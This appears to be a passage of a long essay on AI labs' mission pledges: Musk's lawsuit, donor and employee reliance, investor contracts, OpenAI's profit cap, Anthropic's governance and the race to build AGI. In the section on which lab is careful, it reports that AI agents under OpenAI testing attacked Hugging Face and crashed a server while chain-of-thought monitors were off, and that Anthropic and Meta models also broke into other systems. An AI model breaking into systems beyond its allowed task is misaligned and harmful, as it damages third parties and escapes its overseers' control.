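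Musk said at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that his lawyers were preparing to. No ruling on an appeal had emerged by late November, when *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on his next trial against OpenAI, still described the case simply as a loss. It isn't clear whether he has filed an appeal. He may have to wait, because an appeal normally follows the end of the whole case, and in July he won an order that could lead to a hearing of his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).

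### Does it matter that Musk wanted a for-profit too?

OpenAI has replied to Musk, in and out of court, that he was happy to have a for-profit as long as he ran it. The evidence for this is good. He sought majority equity in 2017, and early in 2018 he proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow".

This weakens Musk's claim that nonprofit status was a fixed condition of his gifts. If he would have given the money anyway, he didn't give it in reliance on OpenAI's staying a nonprofit. But proposing one change doesn't mean he agreed to a different one. If a woman lends her brother a van for his charity and he turns down her offer to go into business together, he still can't use her van to start the business with someone else. Musk did insist during the same talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", though it is hard to see how a company attached to Tesla would have been one.

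Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was outside the quarrel and also expected the donors to mind. After Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is useful evidence when applying loss prevention, which depends on what the speaker had good reason to believe. If an executive at another company could guess how donors understood their gifts, so could OpenAI's leaders.

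Musk is an awkward representative for the other donors because he owns a competing lab. Some of them also gave on quite different terms. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, committed $30 million in 2017, and one of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The board seat gave it a way to protect its interests that small donors didn't have. A donor who attached conditions to a gift, and who objects only to the changes of October 2025, such as the end of the profit cap, may still have time to sue, since a three-year limit would run until 2028.

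Such a donor's loss is that the money isn't doing what they gave it for. The natural remedy is to put an equivalent sum back to work for that purpose, rather than to refund a donor who had already decided to part with the money. Musk's request that any damages go to the nonprofit makes sense for that reason, whatever his motives.

### Staff who chose OpenAI for its structure

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's case through a brief by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They wrote that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit, and that staff commonly told candidates its governance set it apart from competitors such as Google and Anthropic. They said managers made the same argument to people who were thinking of leaving, including some of the twelve.

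OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. It added that Anthropic was already a PBC and some of the former employees now worked there. The first part was a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit, and it became fairer a few weeks later, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The remark about Anthropic was irrelevant because Anthropic never told recruits that a charity controlled it, so nobody joined it for that reason.

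Ilya Sutskever's public comments, like his private email about openness and recruitment, are evidence that the mission helped OpenAI to hire. In 2018 he told The New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, and that others had done the same. These people could still have relied on the mission even though they weren't poor. OpenAI had paid Sutskever himself more than $1.9 million in 2016.

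Suppose an engineer accepted $300,000 a year at OpenAI in 2016 instead of $500,000 at Google because OpenAI was a nonprofit. If she stayed for three years, she gave up $600,000 on paper. To claim that money, she would have to show what OpenAI told her and that she would otherwise have taken the Google job. She would also have to subtract whatever she later gained from a stake in the for-profit. Early employees who received and kept such a stake have often made far more from the change to a for-profit than they gave up in salary.

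Such an employee can still have a moral complaint. She may have spent three years building something she would not have chosen to build. Money doesn't give her those years back, and courts seldom compensate for their loss.

The law does help people whose employer lied to them when hiring them. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), which Gonzalez Rogers cited, a man left a job in New York for one in Los Angeles after the new employer allegedly falsely assured him about job security and the company's finances. California's supreme court let him sue for fraud. A promise implies an intention to keep it, so making one without that intention can be a lie.

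Most of OpenAI's early recruits can't use this rule. Someone who joined in 2016 was told, correctly, that OpenAI was a nonprofit. The best claims would belong to people who joined between November 2017, when Brockman wrote under the heading "our plan" that "maybe we should flip to a for profit", and March 2019, when OpenAI announced the new company. If recruiters assured them that OpenAI would stay as it was, and the people instructing the recruiters expected otherwise, their claims would be close to Lazar's. The time limit that barred Musk's claims would probably bar theirs too.

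Most employees can realistically claim they were owed a warning and the ability to act on it. OpenAI owed them early notice of a change in structure, a chance to leave without losing what they had earned, and freedom to tell new recruits why they had left. Until May 2024 it did badly on the last two, because it asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after reporters exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Even so, the threat of losing them probably discouraged people from warning others.

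### Did governments give the labs anything because of their missions?

The clearest case is tax exemption, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted OpenAI in 2016 based on its stated charitable purpose. The IRS could not lawfully have exempted a company that existed to enrich its owners. The sum was modest. If every donor had taken a deduction at a top tax rate of 37%, the $130.5 million in gifts would have cost the government about $48 million. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money came from tax-exempt foundations. The IRS also does not need promissory estoppel, because it can revoke an exemption or charge tax.

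There is little evidence that the labs' missions won them lighter regulation. Altman described OpenAI's unusual structure to senators in May 2023, and Congress passed no general AI law afterwards. But Congress has failed to pass many other laws, and no legislator is known to have held back because of OpenAI's mission. That July, the White House chose voluntary commitments over binding rules for seven companies, including ordinary corporations such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

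In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The first three said they wanted to benefit humanity, while xAI said it wanted to understand the universe. The equal ceilings suggest that a lab didn't need a mission to benefit humanity to get the work, though officials may still have found such missions reassuring in general.

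Access to public data is a better example of reliance, though the assurance involved was narrower than a mission. From 2015 a London hospital trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to develop an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. DeepMind said publicly that it would never link the data to Google accounts or products. In 2018 it announced that the team behind the app would move into Google. Google said that the hospitals would keep control of their data, but critics thought the move broke the spirit of DeepMind's assurance. For a hospital deciding whether to share records, a statement about where the data will go is much more useful than one about benefiting humanity.

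The best evidence of a government relying on OpenAI comes from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave up their chance to oppose its restructuring in return for specific commitments. This forbearance counts as reliance in the law of promissory estoppel, just as spending money does. They gave up a significant advantage, because stopping the restructuring beforehand would have been much easier than undoing it now. If OpenAI broke those commitments, the two states would have a strong complaint even without their written agreements. But they relied on terms they had negotiated line by line, and their insistence on putting those terms in writing suggests they weren't willing to rely on the mission alone.

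Members of the public could also have relied on the missions less visibly, for example by deciding not to campaign for stricter laws because OpenAI seemed to be in responsible hands. There is no good evidence of how many people did this. Anyone who did would struggle to identify what they had lost, since one more campaigner would rarely have changed the law.

### People who relied and people who are merely exposed

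Most of the people whom AGI will affect have never done anything because of a lab's mission statement. A fisherman in Chile who has never heard of OpenAI gave it no money and turned down no other job to work there, so it can't have disappointed him in the way it may have disappointed Musk or the twelve former employees. But if one of its systems helped someone start a pandemic, he would be in as much danger as they would.

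He has a serious complaint if OpenAI endangers him carelessly, but it has nothing to do with reliance. He would have the same complaint against a lab that had never mentioned humanity. (If OpenAI's Charter is a promise to each person, he may also have a claim under that, but that claim doesn't come from reliance either.)

The remedies differ too. A donor who learns in time that a lab has changed its plans can keep her money, and an engineer can take another job. Telling the fisherman doesn't help him, because he can't avoid the risk. If a lab announced that it cared only about profit, people would soon stop donating or joining in reliance on its mission, but the fisherman would be no safer.

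## Can later commitments to investors override an earlier public pledge?

Investors have put far more money into the labs than donors did, and they hold contracts. OpenAI published its Charter a year before creating the company that took investors' money, so its pledge to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit came before any promise to shareholders. If the pledge conflicts with a later promise, the later promise might cancel or weaken it. Or both might still bind OpenAI, which would then have to break one of them.

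### Promising the same thing twice

David Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, gives three marks of an obligation:

1. It makes sense to do the thing simply because you are obliged to, even if you can see no other point in it.
2. You leave certain considerations out when deciding whether to do it. If you have promised to go on holiday with a friend, you don't reconsider because someone else invites you somewhere nicer.
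3. If you don't do it, guilt and blame are normally appropriate, and you may need to ask for forgiveness.

None of these marks implies that you ought, all things considered, to carry out the obligation. Owens follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought someone can have a real obligation and still be right not to carry it out.

Natural-right theorists trace the power to promise to each person's freedom to act as they please. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius compared making a promise to giving away property. A man who has given his horse to one neighbour can't then give it to another, and Thomas Hobbes drew the same conclusion about promises: "A former covenant makes void a later." If Hobbes was right, OpenAI has had no power since 2018 to promise investors anything that conflicts with the Charter, and any such promise is void.

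Owens offers a counterexample to Hobbes's view that only the earlier of two conflicting promises binds. If you promise to have lunch with a friend, then promise to help John move house at the same time, and John can't move without you, you should probably skip lunch.

Owens finds that the promise to John does not cancel the promise of lunch, because all three marks are still present. Going to lunch because you promised would be a mistake, but an intelligible one. You should ignore your own convenience when choosing between the two promises. You also owe your friend an apology, and perhaps a free lunch. Owens makes the same point with a graver case. Suppose you promise a scarce drug to one group of patients, then discover that it would save more lives elsewhere. Even if you are right to save the larger group, you wrong the people you promised, and you would wish you had never made the promise.

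On Owens's view, a lab can be bound by conflicting promises to humanity and to its investors, and it wrongs someone whichever promise it breaks. This seems right for companies. Investors couldn't do business if any public statement might void a signed contract, and a pledge to the public would be worthless if the next contract could cancel it. Most natural-right theorists now accept something similar. They deny that a promise to rob a bank can bind, but allow that a person who makes two conflicting appointments may be bound by both.

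Many investor contracts don't conflict with the Charter, which allowed for heavy fundraising, so paying investors for their money is no breach. The rights to AGI are a better example of a conflict. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that OpenAI had said licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity" rather than investors. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Hobbes would have to call that term void. On Owens's account, Microsoft's claim is valid, but the public still has a fair complaint.

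### What the investors knew

OpenAI's early investors had little reason to complain if the mission cost them money. The chapter quotes a partnership agreement that required OpenAI's for-profit to "give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants" (exempt purposes are the charitable ones behind the nonprofit's tax exemption). OpenAI's website advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The 2023 investment contract also put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

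These terms limited what OpenAI promised its early investors in the first place. They bought a share of whatever profit remained after OpenAI had attended to its mission. If OpenAI had given up $1 billion in sales to honour the Charter, it would have kept its word to both the investors and the public. Similarly, if you tell John that you will help him move unless your lunch goes ahead, you don't break your promise to him by going to lunch.

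An investor might also know about the Charter but have a contract that doesn't mention it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a promise doesn't bind if the promisee was at fault in accepting it, for example because she knew that keeping it would mean wronging someone. Owens disagrees. Suppose a man has promised to lend a book to an acquaintance, and a woman who knows this but needs the book much more persuades him to promise it to her instead. Owens thinks the second promise still binds him, because keeping track of his promises is his responsibility.

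An investor who presses for a term knowing that it conflicts with a lab's public pledge may have a valid contract, but if the lab can't keep both promises, that investor has a weaker claim to sympathy than one who didn't know about the pledge. English law makes a similar distinction when someone persuades another person to break a contract. In 1852 the soprano Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London when Frederick Gye, who ran a rival opera house, offered her more money. *Lumley v. Gye* (1853) held that a person who knowingly induces someone to break such a contract can be liable for the loss, though a jury later found for Gye because he had honestly believed that Wagner was free to leave. The Charter isn't a contract with the public, so nobody could sue an investor on this basis, but the investor's knowledge of the earlier pledge still matters morally.

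Later investors asked for more than the early ones. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year.

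The new investors made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure, but OpenAI hadn't promised them that it would change. Similarly, if a builder says he will start work only once you have planning permission, you haven't promised him that you will get it. OpenAI could have kept its old structure without breaking its word to SoftBank, though it would have had less money. So before October 2025 the new investors had given OpenAI a large financial reason to change, but they had no claim that could compete with the Charter.

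Since OpenAI's restructuring, investors have had a stronger claim to money than the early investors had. They own ordinary shares with no limit on their value, and OpenAI's directors must consider their interests in most decisions. Their claim is still weak on safety and security, where the attorneys general's terms allow the directors to consider only the mission. Anyone who has bought shares since the restructuring could also have read the Charter on OpenAI's website first.

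### The profit cap in numbers

The cap on investors' returns reserved something for the public more clearly than any other term. OpenAI limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples for later rounds.

Suppose an investor put in $10 million in 2019 for a stake that carried 1% of everything the company would ever pay out, but with a limit of $1 billion on what she could receive. OpenAI's real contracts were more complicated.

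| Total the company pays out | Her 1% | She keeps, with the cap | Nonprofit gets from her stake, with the cap | She keeps, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion | $100 billion |

The cap affected the investor only if OpenAI paid out more than $100 billion in total. Beyond that point, every dollar from her stake went to the nonprofit. Without the cap, she keeps everything her stake earns, and the nonprofit depends on the returns from its own shares.

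The court order in Musk's case mentions a company-wide cap of above $250 billion. With a cap of exactly $250 billion and a total payout of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake. The stake does better only if the payout is below about $340 billion. The final cap was probably well above $250 billion, because later investors added to it and The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. OpenAI had therefore loosened the cap before removing it.

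At the $1.4 trillion valuation in Texas's lawsuit, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $364 billion, up from about $130 billion a year earlier. New share sales may have diluted that stake, but even 20% would be worth $280 billion, more than any other charitable foundation owns.

A high valuation doesn't settle whether the public did well from the exchange, because the old right to the surplus above the cap was worth most in extreme outcomes. Suppose the total cap had reached $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $1.4 trillion, the right to the surplus would be worth nothing and a 26% stake would be worth $364 billion. If OpenAI instead had an even chance of paying out $2.8 trillion or nothing, the average payout would be the same, but the right to the surplus would be worth $1.4 trillion in the good case, or $700 billion on average. The stake would still average $364 billion.

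A company trying to build AGI is much closer to the second case. OpenAI wrote the cap to guard against a few owners of AGI collecting a large part of everyone's income. The foundation's warrant restores some of that protection, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show how much.

The nonprofit agreed to trade the surplus to investors. Its agreement would settle the question if it had owned the surplus outright, but it held the surplus for the public. Someone who represents the people to whom a promise was made can't always release the promisor on their behalf.

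### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic has promised its investors and the public roughly the same thing from the start, so its earlier and later promises conflict less. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic tells buyers about its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation but doesn't rank its purpose above their returns. OpenAI made a stronger statement in 2023, when it told investors that the mission came first, but it has since given investors better terms.

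Anthropic protects its mission mainly through votes. The table combines Anthropic's own description with details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article.

| Shares | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and the founders | 49.9% on general matters |
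| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, enough to elect three directors |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| Class N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees whose job is to keep Anthropic to its purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as independent and "financially disinterested". Public shareholders have almost no power, and Anthropic warned them, in a line that Lichtenberg quotes, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Someone who buys shares after reading that has little reason to complain that she couldn't stop Anthropic from spending money on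 safety.

But a warning to investors only limits what investors can demand. It gives the public no way to make the company pursue its mission. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and that the words didn't bind it. In the same article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a better example of what Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, can do. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Elon Musk, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The law would have protected directors of a public benefit corporation whether they refused the offer or accepted it.

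Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has at least warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can weigh that risk against the share price, but most of the people who would bear it own no shares.

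The Trust is the body best placed to refuse a profitable but dangerous plan, but its power is limited. According to 凤凰网, a board committee can refuse the Trust's choice of one designated director among its four, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes more broadly that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. How well the mission is protected may therefore depend on what Anthropic's employees want.

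### Staff and suppliers

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social aims. Suppose shares in a clean company are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute a river offers $110. A shareholder might give up $10 a share to save the river if the decision were hers alone. But her few votes won't decide the outcome, so she may as well take the money, and so may everyone else. Directors who want to keep their jobs then have a reason to pollute before a bidder does.

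*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies this idea to AI labs, but finds that the danger comes from employees and the big technology companies that supply the labs' computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist shareholders, but gave large stakes to both of these groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can halt the company by leaving or turning off the servers.

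The main evidence is the failed attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. The board did not answer to shareholders, but staff threatened to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Staff also had a lot of money at stake. A few months later they could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its value a year earlier. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

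This explains well why the board lost, but it is weaker evidence about why the staff revolted, and the chapter is openly speculative. The board said publicly that Altman hadn't been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and employees may have thought that was too little reason to upend the company they worked for. Staff can also pull a lab toward its mission. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety, and twelve former employees spoke up for OpenAI's nonprofit in Musk's lawsuit.

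The argument still matters for Anthropic because the company's structure is strongest against shareholders. A hostile bidder can't overcome the founders' 50.1%, so the takeover that worried Hart and Zingales is very unlikely. But employees own shares whose price now changes every day, and they may get the deciding vote on a director whom the Trust wants and the board doesn't. If that director had proposed a costly delay to a new model, the employees' vote would also affect the value of their own savings.

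The chapter suggests paying staff more when a lab meets safety targets, but such awards usually run for about three years, and some dangers could take much longer to appear. It also discusses bonds that a company has to repay only if it fails to meet its social goals. A lab that sold them would owe its investors more if it abandoned its mission, so its promise to them would reinforce its pledge to the public. But it would be difficult to find people willing to lend billions of dollars in the hope that the lab meets its goals and doesn't have to repay them.

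### "Without the money, there is no mission"

A lab's best defence is that it could keep its original pledge only by making the later commitments to investors. OpenAI has argued that neither donations nor investments with capped returns could pay for AGI. Similarly, a charity that promises to feed a village doesn't break that promise by mortgaging its van to buy the food. Even if OpenAI had to build AGI itself, which is a separate question, the defence depends on several further claims.

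One argument for OpenAI is that it couldn't have raised enough money on its old terms, which capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 under the cap, and SoftBank's round could have reached $20 billion even without a restructuring, although the investors may have expected one later. OpenAI could therefore raise money under the cap, but perhaps not enough. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and OpenAI competes for the same chips, so its case on this point is fairly strong.

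OpenAI has a weaker case that it had to give up so much. It could have raised the cap without removing it. SoftBank's round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so a limit of 20 times the investment would have affected those investors only if OpenAI became worth about $6 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. But if he is right about competition, enormous profits are unlikely and a high cap would have cost investors little. OpenAI could reply that caps make shares hard to value and harder to list on a stock exchange, but those problems are much less serious than the failure of the mission.

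The lab also has to show that it decided for the right kind of reason. Owens imagines that you promise to go on holiday with a friend, then injure yourself shortly before the trip. If the injury is bad enough, you can stay at home without wronging your friend. But if it is minor, and you drop out only because you could also take a more attractive holiday with someone else, you wrong your friend, even if dropping out is the sensible choice overall. A promise is supposed to exclude that kind of attraction from your decision. Similarly, if OpenAI needed to end the cap to keep working on its mission, it may have wronged nobody. But if that need would not have been enough without the prospect of larger fortunes for investors and staff, OpenAI wronged the public, even if its decision was wise.

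OpenAI has a particular difficulty here, because by founding a nonprofit it may have ruled out the need for money as a reason to break its promise. As in the case of the scarce drug, breaking the promise might do more good than keeping it, but the promise was meant to exclude that kind of reason.

A lab can also create the financial need that it later cites as a reason for breaking its pledge. Owens mentions a borrower who knowingly takes on more debt than he can repay and who should feel guilty toward whichever lender he lets down. Anthropic's computing commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its revenue is growing fast, so it may well be able to pay. But if it later says that it can't afford to delay a dangerous model, its own contracts will be a large part of the reason.

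Even a lab that passed all these tests would owe the public an explanation for breaking its promise, and perhaps compensation. The foundation's very large stake serves as compensation, but OpenAI still owes the explanation. It could begin by publishing the final size of the cap and the number of shares in the warrant.

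## Does the mission justify building dangerous AI quickly?

OpenAI has warned since 2018 that a race to build AGI could leave too little time for safety. It says it needed investors' money to build AGI, but that doesn't explain why a company with a mission to benefit humanity should build AGI itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called building AI too fast "reckless" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, yet his company is among the few at the front of the race. Both companies answer that the race would continue without them and would probably go worse.

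### The argument for being in front

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not our lab builds it.
2. The labs at the frontier will have the most influence over how it turns out.
3. We are more careful, or have better aims, than the labs that would take our place.
4. So we should be at the frontier, and preferably in the lead.

Amodei (2026) states the first premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". OpenAI relies on the second in its Charter, saying it has to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would be "insufficient".

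The third premise is central to OpenAI's 2025 letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI wrote that without more capital it would have been overtaken by richer companies "with no commitment to developing safe and socially beneficial AI". It pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and that Elon Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI.

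Anthropic's version relies more on setting an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

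### Is it coming anyway?

If one lab quit, the others would almost certainly carry on. For a lab deciding alone whether to stay in the race, the first premise only has to mean that. But "inevitable" suggests that nobody could stop or slow AI even by acting together, and many people at the labs don't believe that. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

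Amodei also wants governments to help slow AI down, though he considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) gives the opposite advice in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if that failed.

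Nobody knows whether China would agree to a pause, but governments are less likely to attempt one if the leading companies tell them it can't work. Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably end in doom "self-fulfilling", and the belief that AI will inevitably arrive soon can be self-fulfilling too.

### What does a lead buy?

Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives both points more weight, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race when it races, and that it could pull them toward better practices from second place. If second place provides most of the influence, the second premise supports staying close to the front more than it supports leading. OpenAI's Charter also requires only that OpenAI be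 at the cutting edge, which several labs can share.

A lead could also give a lab time to pause near the end of development and make its system safe before anyone overtook it. But a lab three months ahead can pause for only three months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and in November that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his figures, an American lab is unlikely to gain that much time by beating the others.

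### Who is the careful one?

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each believe that they are the most careful lab, at least three of them are wrong. Each lab also has reasons to distrust its own belief, since its staff chose to work there and know their own good intentions much better than their rivals'.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against OpenAI's version of the premise. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the testing three days later. It has admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on those tests. OpenAI had dismissed xAI in its 2025 letter as a company without a charitable mission, but having such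 a mission didn't ensure that OpenAI ran its monitors.

Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems, though less seriously. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That is good advice, but it makes it harder for any lab to claim to be the careful one. Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. If other labs did the same, outsiders could compare the labs, and the third premise would depend less on each lab's opinion of itself.

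A lab may be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to match them would still leave everyone in danger.

### When every lab accepts the argument

Several founders of AI labs responded to a lab they distrusted by starting another one. Musk testified that he helped found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google's DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to focus more on safety. Musk also left and started xAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called his trial "a gigantic irony" because he was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit rival "in the exact space".

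A simple model shows how this can backfire even if the founders are sincere. Suppose a lab working alone would need 120 months to build AGI, but half of what each lab learns leaks to the others through papers, products and departing staff. With *n* labs, each one advances 1 + 0.5(*n* − 1) times as fast as a lone lab. Suppose the necessary safety research takes 60 months however many labs there are. If the labs finish it before they build AGI, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and each month of research left undone adds one percentage point.

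| Labs | Months until AGI | Missing months of safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 17% |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 25% |

The second and third labs add no risk in this model, but the fourth more than triples it. Suppose the fifth lab is so careful that nothing can go wrong if it wins, while the risk if any other lab wins is 25%. If the fifth lab has a one-in-five chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, which is still higher than the 17% without it. Its founders would need a better than 32% chance of winning (1 − 17/25) for joining to reduce the risk, and the founders of the other labs may be just as confident.

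These numbers are only illustrative. If very little leaked between labs, a newcomer would hardly speed up the others, and a careful one might reduce the risk. The model also gives a month of safety research the same value in 2016 as in 2026. Amodei would object to that, because he thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense when models were too primitive to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the race has harmed safety less so far than the model suggests. But the months just before AGI then matter even more, and close rivals find those months hardest to give up.

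OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. This is a real benefit that the model leaves out. One lab working alone for ten years would have plenty of time for safety research, but it might end up with far too much power. In 2025, however, OpenAI cited better-funded rivals as a threat to its mission. Both views could be right, but a lab can't cite the benefits of competition to justify entering and then cite its dangers to justify going faster.

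A lab might also admit that the race is bad and still refuse to drop out on its own. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic this way in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong. If things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

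The bet looks less attractive once Anthropic's chance of winning is included. If that chance is one in three, staying in the race gives a 67% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if Anthropic leaves. The advantage disappears if Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by seven points. Anthropic can also stay in the race while pressing for limits that would bind all the labs, as Amodei says it is doing. That is the most defensible form of the argument, but it justifies only keeping up with rivals, not speeding them up. Staying in the race also leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster, which most people wouldn't accept just because the alternative was worse.

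### How a good purpose becomes a licence

Moral licensing is the idea in psychology that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested it inside a firm in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired more than 3,000 people online for a short transcription job and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. This message increased the number of workers who shirked by about 24%. Further versions of the experiment suggested that the charity had made workers feel entitled to cut corners.

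The wider evidence is weaker than this result suggests. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat a well-known laboratory study of moral licensing, without success. In 2015 they combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected those results for journals' preference for positive findings and found either a small effect or none, depending on the method. A later analysis of 111 experiments by Amanda Rotella and colleagues also found a small effect overall, though it was considerably larger when someone else had seen the original good deed.

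So we don't know whether missions make AI researchers reckless. Online workers who skimp on transcription are also very different from engineers deciding whether to stop a test. But the finding about being seen is a little worrying for AI labs, because they announce their good intentions publicly. A lab could guard against this by asking, before a risky decision, whether it would accept the same decision from a company that cared only about money.

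Even without changing how anyone feels, a mission can also make a lab's promise to benefit people look like permission from those people to put them at risk. A drug company may sincerely want to cure cancer, but it can't put an untested drug in the water supply. It has to find volunteers and tell them what could go wrong. AI labs' missions make the need for consent easy to overlook because they describe humanity only as the beneficiary, although humanity would also bear the risk.

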